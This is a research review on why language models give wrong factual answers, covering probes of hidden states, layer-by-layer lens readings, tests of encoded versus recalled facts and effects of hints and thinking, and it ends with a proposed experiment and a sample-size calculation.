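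Cheang and colleagues conclude that models do not encode truthfulness in their hidden states, only how they recall and use what they have stored. The claim about truthfulness goes further than the data. The probe was trained on 2,000 examples of vectors with 4,096 dimensions, and a larger sample might well have given a better probe. They also report a silhouette coefficient near zero for associated errors and correct answers. This coefficient compares distances within groups with distances between them, and a value near zero means that the two groups overlap. But it uses all dimensions at once, so it can miss a difference confined to a few of them. The probe evidently found some difference that the coefficient didn't reflect.

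The remaining difference may reflect something other than truth, though. The four relations may make up different shares of the correct answers and the associated errors, so a probe at the last position could separate the two groups partly by relation, since it can easily distinguish a question about a birth date from one about a father. It could also learn that certain common first names are usually wrong answers.

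Some uncertainty may also remain when models make associated errors. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and scored how well they agreed. This score separated associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.62 in both models, while the best probe in Mistral reached 0.63. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but repeated sampling may capture nearly all the signal that the probe detected in Mistral.

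These experiments are fairly good evidence that some wrong answers depend on the subject through the same route as correct ones, and that the usual detectors are poor at catching them. The experiments don't show that correct and wrong answers share a mechanism in every respect. None of the experiments tracked the correct answer's token, so in some associated errors the model could still have retrieved the correct answer but favored a wrong one.

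This division uses a different criterion from the one between enrichment and extraction failures. Yu, Cao and colleagues checked whether the correct answer appeared in MLP outputs at the subject, while the test here measures whether the model's output depends on the subject at all. An extraction failure can therefore be either an associated or an unassociated hallucination. If Obama's name evokes both "Honolulu" and "Chicago" and later heads select "Chicago", the error is associated. If the name evokes "Honolulu" but very little reaches the last position, the error is unassociated. So the 78% of errors that counted as extraction failures in Llama-2 don't contradict the 84% that counted as unassociated in LLaMA-3. Someone would have to apply both tests to the same errors to learn how the categories overlap.

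### Whether models register their own errors

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, make the best-known case that models encode information about their own errors. They collected free-form answers from four Mistral and Llama models, excluded refusals, and trained linear probes to detect errors from the hidden state at each token. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table compares the AUROC of several predictors on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

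| Predictor | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score of any token in the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

In Llama, the best probe beat a simple measure of confidence by only 0.04. The probe at the end of the question comes before the model has written anything, so it can't detect whether "Hartford" is true, only whether the model tends to get the question right. It still does nearly as well as the confidence measure.

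That probe may use features of the question that have little to do with the model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that such shortcuts inflate some of the results reported for detectors. For example, if a model usually fails on questions about birthplaces, a classifier that recognises birthplace questions will appear to detect errors. A classifier that also sees the answer may instead rely on whether the question and answer fit together, much as a reader would.

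Orgad and colleagues argue against a universal signal of truth. They trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but few beat the confidence measure. Those that did were mainly trained and tested on tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They infer that models encode truthfulness in several ways, each specific to a skill. A simpler possibility is that each probe learned which questions in its own dataset were hard.

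They also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by how the answers varied. Probes could identify the questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. These scores measure how well a probe picks out one category of question from all the others, so they don't directly test whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones. Still, the result resembles the contrast between unassociated and associated errors, because a wrong answer that the model gives consistently is harder to detect than scattered guesses.

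In their last experiment, the researchers used the probe to choose one of the 30 answers to the same question. This improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories where the model had no clear preference for the right answer. Because the question is the same for every answer, neither the popularity of its subject nor its type can explain how the probe picks the right one. The researchers conclude that a model can encode which answer is correct and still give another.

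This is the strongest evidence in their paper, but it has gaps. They compared the probe with picking an answer at random, taking the most frequent answer and taking the model's usual single answer, but not with picking the answer in which the model had the most confidence. In categories defined by a frequent wrong answer, taking the most frequent answer fails by definition, so only the comparison with random choice is very informative. The sampled answers also contain different words, so a probe trained on trivia may learn which names tend to be right answers.

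Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, looked for errors in attention instead. They treat a question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy. In a question about the year a basketball player was born, the constraint is the player's name. In three sizes of Llama-2, the last position took in more from the constraint when the answer was right. Their detector feeds the attention weights into a logistic regression:

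P(correct) = σ(w · A + b)

A holds the weight that each head in each layer gives to the constraint, w and b come from training, and σ converts the sum into a probability.

Their design controls well for question type, because most of their ten datasets contain a single relation, such as who directed a film. On questions with one constraint, the attention-based detector predicted errors about as well as the model's confidence or slightly worse, and better than the subject's popularity. Combining attention with confidence usually worked best, so attention adds some information to confidence. But attention also predicted popularity, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65, and the combined detector didn't include popularity, so the extra information could still reflect how familiar the subject is.

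Cheang and colleagues tested the same kind of detector on their two groups and got 0.92 for unassociated errors but only 0.58 for associated ones. A detector based on attention to the subject seems to detect when a model answers without using much information about the subject. This is evidence that some errors involve a different process from most correct answers, though that process may just be guessing.

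### Detectors that follow the layers

A detector might do better with information about how an answer developed, and several recent ones use the lens readings from every layer. In an early example, Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on probability curves, and it had an 88% success rate.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) detect errors with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its inputs are measurements from each layer, including the rank and log probability of the emitted token and the entropy of the lens's distribution. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 in six models. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens in the three models tested with both, which suggests that the detector doesn't depend much on decoding the early layers correctly.

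The most useful measurements in all six models were the entropy and log probability at the final layer, which are ordinary measures of confidence. In LLaMA-3-8B, asking the model how confident it was in its answer scored 0.783, compared with 0.790 for the classifier, but asking worked much worse in most of the other models. Classifiers that used all layers except the last did better than those that used only the last. Liu and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers may carry more information about correctness.

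That comparison doesn't isolate the shape of the trajectory. The second-to-last layer gives almost the same measure of confidence as the last, and the inner classifier received measurements from dozens of layers instead of one. A better test would add the earlier layers to a strong measure of confidence and record the improvement. The study also doesn't control for popularity or for question type within TriviaQA.

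In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, Lee and Yoshinaga (2026) had models judge whether statements were true. At each layer they recorded the logits of six groups of words, such as "True", "Yes" and "False", and trained a small neural network on these logits across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the network classified 90.7% of statements correctly, compared with 90.5% for a probe on the full hidden states and 90.0% for the model's own verdict. Six logits per layer were therefore about as useful for this task as the 4,096-dimensional hidden states.

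When the model's verdict was wrong, the gap between the "true" and "false" words was narrower across the layers. Lee and Yoshinaga interpret this as hesitation, but it may only reflect low confidence, which they don't control for. They tested each detector on a topic absent from its training data, which is a useful check on question type. But judging a finished statement is a different task from recalling an answer, so the narrower gap doesn't show how "New York" would rise through the layers.

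Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, argue that probes on a single layer often learn surface patterns of words. Their detector uses the change in the state from one layer to the next instead of the state itself, and it outperformed ordinary probes on reasoning, question answering and toxicity benchmarks. Changes between layers don't exclude information about words, though. All the changes add up to the final state minus the input vector,

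Σ [x(l) − x(l−1)] = x(L) − x(0)

so a classifier that receives every change in full could reconstruct most of the final state, including which word the model is about to produce.

*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) used a trajectory score that requires knowing the correct answer in advance. The score was based on how early the correct token entered the top 100, how steadily its rank improved and how many layers it spent in the top 10. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the model's final confidence. But someone who already has the correct token can check whether the model produced it. A usable detector would have to follow the token the model emits, which has a different trajectory when the answer is wrong. The experiment also covered next words in ordinary text, such as news and stories, and did not control for how common each word was.

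### What hidden states add to simpler predictors

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured directly how much a hidden state adds once a detector has the obvious alternatives. Their baseline combines the answer's identity, its format, its full text, the text of the prompt, and a set of signals from confidence and repeated sampling. They then add one score from a hidden-state probe and record the gain:

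gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

This is a stricter test than comparing a probe with one other predictor at a time, because two weak predictors can predict well when combined. The table compares its controls with those of the other detectors.

| Study | Confidence | Popularity | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheang and colleagues | Separate comparison, roughly equal for associated errors and correct answers | Same as for confidence | No, four relations together |
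| Orgad and colleagues | Separate comparison | No | Only when choosing among answers to one question |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Separate and combined with attention | Separate comparison on some datasets | Yes, mostly one relation per dataset |
| Liu and colleagues | Partly, through the final layer | No | No |
| Lee and Yoshinaga | No | No | Partly, through unseen topics |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, in the baseline | No | Yes, through the prompt text |

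Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the models had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions. The table gives the AUROC in each case.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
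| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

On recall, a hidden-state probe that looked excellent by itself added 0.002 to 0.004 to the baseline's score. On multiple choice, it added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline included the full text of its reply, which usually contained an explanation as well as a letter. Much of the information in the hidden states was therefore also available from the baseline's signals. When the researchers removed confidence and sampling from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, the prompt and answer text alone scored only 0.568, compared with 0.829 for the probe. Most of what the probe found therefore seems to overlap with confidence.

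The tiny gains on recall are weaker evidence about incorrect recall than they appear. Li and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if it contained a catalogue number that doesn't exist. They counted a real number attached to the wrong weakness as correct, though this is the equivalent of giving New York as the capital. The same numbers could also appear in both the training and the test data, and in Qwen the identity of the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Even a large difference in the hidden states could therefore have added almost nothing to the score.

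The multiple-choice task has definite right and wrong answers, and the gain there remained under every control the study included. However, the study didn't control for popularity, and the prompt already contained the correct option, so the model could recognise it without recalling it.

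## What models' behaviour shows about missing and inaccessible facts

The experiments on hidden states need access to a model's internals. Companies don't publish the weights of their largest models, so outsiders can study those models' errors only by varying the question and checking the answers. These tests can show whether a model that answers wrongly would answer correctly under other conditions, but they give no information about individual layers.

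### Encoded facts and known facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models this way to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it has but fails to produce. The models included Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, which were among the strongest at the time. The benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. The models have probably seen the original text, because Wikipedia is a standard source of training data.

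They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in that original context. The prompt gives the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and the model either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. One prompt describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders and ends with "along with bassist", just before the answer, Bobby Paterson.

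A model knows the fact if it answers four short questions without that text. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, in different wordings, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the others. Each model answers each question eight times, and the question's grade g(q) is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. (The grade ignores answers that are only partly right or impossible to judge.) The two definitions are then:

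- encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two prompts with context
- known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without context

The models answered the four questions both with and without thinking (writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer). Calderon and colleagues tested encoding only without thinking, so that a model couldn't work the answer out from other facts. These tests give five profiles, shown here as percentages of facts for five of the models.

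| Model | Encoded, known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known | Not encoded, not known | Not encoded, known only with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

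Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts, respectively, despite encoding them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, now limits the accuracy of the strongest models. Larger Gemma 3 models encoded far more facts, so they also had more encoded facts that they could fail to recall.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two prompts, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each prompt, it would count as encoding 99% of facts but knowing only 66%, even though all the prompts were equally hard. Real results are not independent, so the effect will be smaller.

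The strict rule, which counts a fact as recalled only if the model passes all four questions, makes a large difference to GPT-5's score. Among encoded facts, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. It therefore failed in both directions on only about 8%, so most of the facts that it "could not recall" without thinking were facts it could state in one direction.

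### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall fails more often for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. So a strong model that answers incorrectly about an obscure person may still have encoded the fact. Smaller models such as Gemma 3 4B had much larger gaps in encoding, so this may not apply to the 7- or 8-billion-parameter models that most of the internal evidence comes from.

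Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. The difference disappeared when the models chose among four options, and for nine models the reverse questions were then easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, the options change the task, because once the prompt contains "Love and Money", a model can check whether that band had a bassist called Bobby Paterson, which follows the direction of the original text.

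Calderon and colleagues made 104 comparisons of overall success rates on literal and more conversational versions of a question, and found no statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Jiang and colleagues, however, found many cases in which a new wording turned a right answer into a wrong one. Both results can be true, because a model could miss different facts under each wording and still have the same overall success rate.

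### Whether the context gives the answer away

The claim that the strongest models encode nearly everything depends on the prompts that include context. If a model can infer the answer from the preceding text, a correct completion doesn't show that it had stored the answer. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to select the facts and instructed it to reject guessable answers, such as "South Africa" after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg.

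That removes the easy cases, but 100 words of accurate background can still rule out many wrong answers. A model that has read about Glasgow's music scene in the 1980s might name Paterson as a likely bassist without having stored who founded this band. Gemma 3 1B succeeded on only 14.3% of the facts in context, so the answers can't be obvious from the text alone, but stronger models also guess better. One could measure how much guessing raises the scores by using articles about events after a model's training data ended, or invented articles in the same style. Calderon and colleagues report no such control, so the 95–98% is probably somewhat too high, by an unknown amount.

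A model might also complete the Wikipedia sentence correctly because it has memorised the passage. In the three-step account, recall starts from the subject's name, while continuing a memorised paragraph could depend on many other words in it. The model might therefore not have linked "Love and Money" to Paterson in a way that would let it answer a short question.

### How thinking helps with simple facts

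In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, but only about 5 to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. In Gemini-3-Pro, it raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. In GPT-5, it shrank the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

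With thinking, these models also became more consistent, giving the correct answer in a larger share of their eight attempts. This suggests that thinking did not help just by making the answers more varied, so that some happened to be right. Gemma 3 models, which Calderon and colleagues simply prompted to reason step by step, mostly became less consistent.

Reasoning helps models answer questions like "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?", even though there are no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons, mainly in experiments on Gemini-2.5-Flash. The first is extra computation. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Ordinary reasoning gave 27.9% and 56.9%,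 so filler seems to provide most of the gain when the model has a single try. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, which suggests that length matters as well as the switch into thinking mode. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse.

Thinking also helps because related facts make the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the model the rest with thinking turned off. In one example, the model correctly named the tenth king when given a list of the first nine, but named the seventh when given filler of similar length. Over up to 100 attempts per question, the lists of facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

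Reasoning traces that contained false facts were less likely to lead to correct answers. On the harder set of questions, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. The false facts may have caused the wrong answers, or both may have had a common cause.

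The Wikipedia opening used in the encoding test is also a list of true, related facts, so it should help recall in the same way. A model may be able to recall some "encoded" facts only with that help.

### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models a much smaller hint, the first token of the correct answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (not Ruscio and Thompson's paper with the same main title), they started each model's reply with that token and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions. They excluded single-token answers because the hint would have been the whole answer.

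The gold-token hint corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of errors, and at least 40% in every model except the three least accurate. It also turned some right answers into wrong ones, including 5.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected about the same share of them. Ruscio and Thompson repaired a broadly similar share of full answers by editing the final state, though they used different questions and models.

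Sok and colleagues then started the replies with other text. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 percentage points on average. On TriviaQA questions, the gold token raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 66.3% to 86.1%, while a plausible wrong token lowered it to 51.7%. The phrase "Given the question, my answer is:" changed accuracy by less than one point. These controls show that the benefit depends on which token the model receives. They don't show that the model already had the answer, because a reply that starts with the wrong token is unlikely to become the right answer.

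However, the gold token carries information about the answer. If a model finds 20 cities equally likely and only two begin with the gold token, supplying that token raises its chance of being right from 5% to 50%, although it has recalled nothing new. Longer first tokens helped more than short ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

Sok and colleagues tested this explanation with pairs of questions that called for the same type of answer. They gave the model each question with the opening token of its correct answer and, separately, with the opening token of its partner's answer. The model had given the two tokens similar probabilities beforehand. If the token only narrowed the options, the model should continue from either one with equal confidence. Four models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore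 show some recognition beyond the information in the token, but it is fairly weak. The correct token may also suit the question in ways that the pairing doesn't control for, such as by starting a Polish-looking surname when the question is about Poland.

The models couldn't use this recognition to correct themselves. In Llama-3.1-8B, trying 36 possible first characters produced a correct candidate for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one.

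Sok and colleagues also compared the hint with sampled reasoning. In at least one of 16 attempts at step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 77% of the questions where the gold token had corrected its error, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong. They describe this test as Calderon and colleagues' criterion for an encoded fact, but that criterion excludes thinking and requires a majority of correct answers. One success in 16 is much easier to achieve and could come from a guess.

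### Errors that disappear under another wording

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026; not the Kim of the multiple-choice study) sorted errors by whether any equivalent way of asking got the right answer. They varied the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. If any variant produced the correct answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from experiments in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. If every variant failed and the model never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation, a clinical term for false memories that fill a gap. They counted the rest as expressed uncertainty.

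| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With a variant that invites "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Nearly two-thirds of the errors disappeared under at least one variant. Most of those that persisted came with an admission of uncertainty when the instructions allowed it, so they look more like guesses than firmly stored falsehoods.

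The semantic illusion category is very broad, though. In the median case, only 17% of rewordings in Gemma and 13% in Llama led to the right answer. Each question gets 150 attempts, from ten wordings, three instructions and five sampling settings. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of being right, 95% of questions would have at least one success. The real attempts are far from independent, so luck will explain fewer cases than that, but one success is still weak evidence that the model has the fact. On the other hand, Kim and colleagues point out that testing more variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors that rewording can't fix.

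Kim and colleagues also found that seven methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of semantic illusions but only 3.9% of confabulations. They take this as evidence that the categories are distinct, since the methods used only the original question. But some of the difference is to be expected, because if several small changes to the prompt or sampling have already produced the right answer, another change is more likely to produce it too.

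The two classifications don't match. If a model answers a question wrongly under every wording but correctly completes the Wikipedia sentence, its error is a confabulation by one definition, while the fact is encoded by the other.

### What "inaccessible" leaves open

If the encoding test is roughly right, the strongest models rarely store only a false association for a WikiProfile fact. They may store both a false association and the true one, in which case errors would occur when the false one overrides the true one. In smaller models, more of the facts could be missing or stored incorrectly.

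Models' trouble with reverse questions is consistent with a failed stage of recall, because a model that has learned to load "Bobby Paterson" when it processes the name "Love and Money" may not load "Love and Money" when it processes "Bobby Paterson". Meaningless filler also helps, which suggests that recall sometimes needs more computation than a direct answer allows. Cueing gives some support to the idea that correct answers lose out to competing ones. Supplying the gold token fixed about two-thirds of errors when that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when it had ranked below 1,000th. However, supplying the token removes every competitor, so the result doesn't show why a competitor was ahead.

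A model may guess even when it has stored the fact. For example, it may guess "New York" when asked only to name the US capital, but still write "Washington" in a passage about the capital's founding. Guessing on one question is therefore weak evidence about what the model has stored.

Different processes can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose two models answer "New York" when asked only for the capital of the USA, but "Washington" after a paragraph of context, after some thinking or after a hint. In the first model, early layers load too little information about the USA, and the extra text makes up for it. In the second, "Washington" is the top candidate at a middle layer, but "New" overtakes it near the end, and the extra text adds just enough support to reverse the result. Calderon and colleagues would give both models the same profile.

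## How to design a test that could settle the question

No study so far has compared right and wrong answers while controlling for all of the following at once: the subject of the question, how common the answer is, how confident the model was, and whether it recalled or guessed. The experiment proposed below would do so. Nobody has run it, but most of its controls come from existing studies. A small group could run it on two open models of about 8 billion parameters, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Testing two model families is better than testing one because Choe and colleagues found signs that Qwen and Llama load facts in different places.

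The test should show whether a model's internal states differ between true and false answers when everything else is equal. Researchers should write down their measures, cut-offs and main comparisons before they look at any of those states.

### Questions that fill all four cells

The experiment needs enough answers of four kinds: right and recalled, right and guessed, wrong and recalled, and wrong and guessed. Right recalled answers and wrong guesses are easy to find. Right guesses should be fairly common for relations with few possible answers, such as a person's native language. Wrong answers that depend strongly on the subject, as recalled answers do, are scarcer and made up only 11% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers in the data from Cheang and colleagues.

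The questions could come from PopQA or Wikidata and cover about ten relations, with both famous and obscure subjects. To sort the answers, the group can adapt an idea from Saynova and colleagues, who used invented subjects to find answers that a model gives without having stored anything. For each answer, the group computes a recall score:

R = log-odds(answer | real name) − average log-odds(answer | invented names)

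The invented names should suggest the same country and the same kind of person or thing as the real name. Suppose a model says that a Japanese novelist was born in Tokyo, and gives "Tokyo" a probability of 60% for her name and 40% for invented Japanese names. The odds are 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of only 2.25, so the answer looks like a guess. If the model had instead given "Kanazawa" 30% for her name and 1% for the invented ones, the odds would differ by a factor of about 42, and the answer would look like recall, whether or not it was correct.

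An answer could count as recalled if the real name multiplies the odds by at least 10, and as guessed if it multiplies them by less than 3. These cut-offs are arbitrary. Answers in between would stay out of the four cells. Invented names are unfamiliar, which can itself change how a model answers, so real people from the same country would make a useful second baseline. No invented country can suggest America the way an invented name can suggest Japan, so countries are poor subjects for this test and "New York" is useful only as an illustration.

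The group should compute the recall score on three wordings that it uses for nothing else. Otherwise, a quirk of one prompt could affect both an answer's label and its trajectory. The score depends only on the model's outputs, so unlike the labels that Cheang and colleagues used, it doesn't partly determine the later attention measurements.

Each question then needs four more wordings for the main measurements. The most useful facts are those that the model gets right under one of these wordings and wrong under another. Jiang and colleagues introduced this comparison, but their wordings often differed before the subject's name. It would be better to use wordings that differ only after it:

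- "Isaac Barrow was an expert in the field of"
- "Isaac Barrow worked in the academic field of"

The model's internal state at "Barrow" can't depend on later words, so it is the same in both runs if everything before the name is identical, including any worked examples. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the difference must arise after the model has processed the name. A smaller second set of prompts could vary the words before the name, to test whether that wording affects how the model loads information about the subject.

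The group must exclude hedges and unrelated phrases. A second language model can judge which answers these are, as in the work of Gupta and colleagues, but someone should check a few hundred of its judgements by hand. Pairs whose right and wrong answers share a first token, such as "San Francisco" and "San Diego", belong in a separate analysis.

The group also needs pairs in which both wordings give the right answer, and pairs in which both give the same wrong one. The first kind matters because Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that changing the question alters most of the important components even when both answers are right. They left out the second kind, which would show how much the wording matters when both answers are wrong.

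### Following the tokens through the layers

At every layer, the group records the ranks of the gold token, the emitted token and eight same-relation decoys, as in Ruscio and Thompson's *On the Tip of the Tongue*. The software should tokenize the prompt and answer together to find each answer's first token, because a tokenizer may split a word differently when a space comes before it. The group should record the first token of every accepted name for an answer, because Yeom and colleagues showed that a model can split its probability between those names.

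Researchers can check whether the answer starts at the first position of the reply by measuring how often a model's fully correct replies begin with the first token of an accepted name. Ruscio and Thompson continued only if the share was above 70%. With three worked examples in the prompt, every model they tested reached at least 94%.

The group should use both the logit lens and the tuned lens, but compare crossing layers only within the same lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a model completing a phrase about "the best of times" with "worst". The relevant computation is visible only at layers 9 to 11 under the logit lens, but from layer 3 under the tuned lens. Changing the lens can therefore shift the apparent onset by about six layers, which is more than the difference this experiment is looking for.

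High ranks can also mislead, because a token with a long vector in the output matrix can rank high even when the state hardly points towards it. In an example from *Contrastive Projection* (2026), "fried" ranked first in the logit lens at layer 5, although its direction accounted for only 0.6% of the squared length of the vector being read, below the paper's 0.89% threshold for ruling out chance alignment. Recording this percentage beside each rank takes almost no extra computation.

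The group should first confirm that its code reproduces the model's own logits at the last layer. This would catch the repeated normalisation that distorted Ruscio and Thompson's first results.

The main measure would be the last point at which the emitted token enters the top 10, which discounts common words that appear early and then drop out. The first entry and other thresholds, such as the top 1 and the top 100, would be secondary measures.

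The gold token needs different treatment because it may never reach the top 10 in a wrong run. The group should record such a token as "never" rather than assign it the final layer. Gao's study assigned the final layer, which made late recall and failed recall look the same. For each wrong run, the group should also record whether the gold token ever ranked above all the decoys and, if so, at which layer it fell below one.

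Later tokens need their own analysis, and they should count only if the model produced the first token itself.

### A model for the crossing layer

A regression can then estimate how each property of an answer is related to its crossing layer:

L = β₀ + β₁·wrong + β₂·recalled + β₃·(wrong × recalled) + β₄·frequency + β₅·lead + β₆·popularity + β₇·length + wording + u(fact) + v(relation) + ε

L is the last crossing layer of the first emitted token. "Wrong" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and "recalled" is 1 for a recalled answer and 0 for a guess. The gap in L between wrong and right guesses is β₁, and the gap between wrong and right recalled answers is β₁ + β₃. β₂ is the difference between recalled and guessed answers when both are right. If β₂ is large and both wrong-right gaps are close to zero, the apparent signs of error in earlier studies may well have been signs of guessing.

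Frequency is the logarithm of how often the first token occurs in a large sample of text. The regression should allow a curved relationship with frequency, because the few most common words behave very differently from the rest under the tuned lens. Popularity could be the logarithm of the subject's Wikipedia page views. Length is the number of tokens in the answer, which matters because Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a longer correct answer emerges later. Wording gives each of the four prompts its own constant.

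Zhang and colleagues matched right and wrong answers by the emitted answer's lead, which is the emitted token's final logit minus the runner-up's. The selection margin would not work for this matching because it is negative whenever the gold token loses, so it nearly duplicates the variable "wrong".

It is debatable whether the regression should include lead. If wrong answers come from a different process that also lowers the model's confidence, adjusting for lead will hide part of the difference the experiment is meant to detect. The group should report the result with and without the adjustment.

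The terms u(fact) and v(relation) are random effects, which estimate how much facts and relations vary around the average. Some facts cross early under every wording, and some relations are easier than others. Including these terms keeps four runs on one fact from counting as four independent pieces of evidence. The model should also let the effect of an error differ between relations, because the contrast between birthplaces and film directors in the data from Ni and colleagues suggests that it might.

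For a pair of runs on one fact, subtracting the right run from the wrong one removes everything they share, including popularity, the relation and u(fact):

ΔL = gap + β₄·Δfrequency + β₅·Δlead + β₇·Δlength + Δwording + error

Here "gap" means the difference that remains when the two answers are equally common, equally long and given with equal confidence. The pairs with two right answers give an estimate of Δwording.

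An invented example shows why frequency matters so much. Suppose an experiment has 200 right and 200 wrong answers, and that a common first token always crosses at layer 18 and a rare one at layer 22:

| First token | Right answers | Wrong answers | Crossing layer, right | Crossing layer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50 | 150 | 18 | 18 |
| Rare | 150 | 50 | 22 | 22 |
| All | 200 | 200 | 21 | 19 |

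Overall, wrong answers seem to emerge two layers earlier than right ones, but only because they start with common tokens more often. Within each row there is no gap. Comparing 50 right with 50 wrong answers in each row would remove the overall gap.

A similar effect has misled researchers working with real data. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Li of the cybersecurity study) disturbed early or late layers and measured how much this hurt predictions on maths solutions and on Wikipedia text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the early layers seemed to matter more for maths, with an interaction of +0.025. But bare spaces made up 8.1% of the tokens to predict in the maths text and 2.5% in the Wikipedia text. Without them, the interaction was −0.025. The original pattern appeared in all five models they audited, so repeating an experiment in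 more models doesn't prevent this error if the mix of tokens stays the same.

Matching only works where right and wrong answers overlap on the features being matched. If almost every wrong answer in a relation begins with "The", researchers have to drop that relation from the comparison. A regression would still produce an estimate, but one that depends mostly on the assumed shape of the frequency curve.

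### How many questions it would take

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting. One layer out of 32 seems reasonable. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 4 layers, a test at the 5% level with 80% power needs

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 4 / 1]² ≈ 126 pairs

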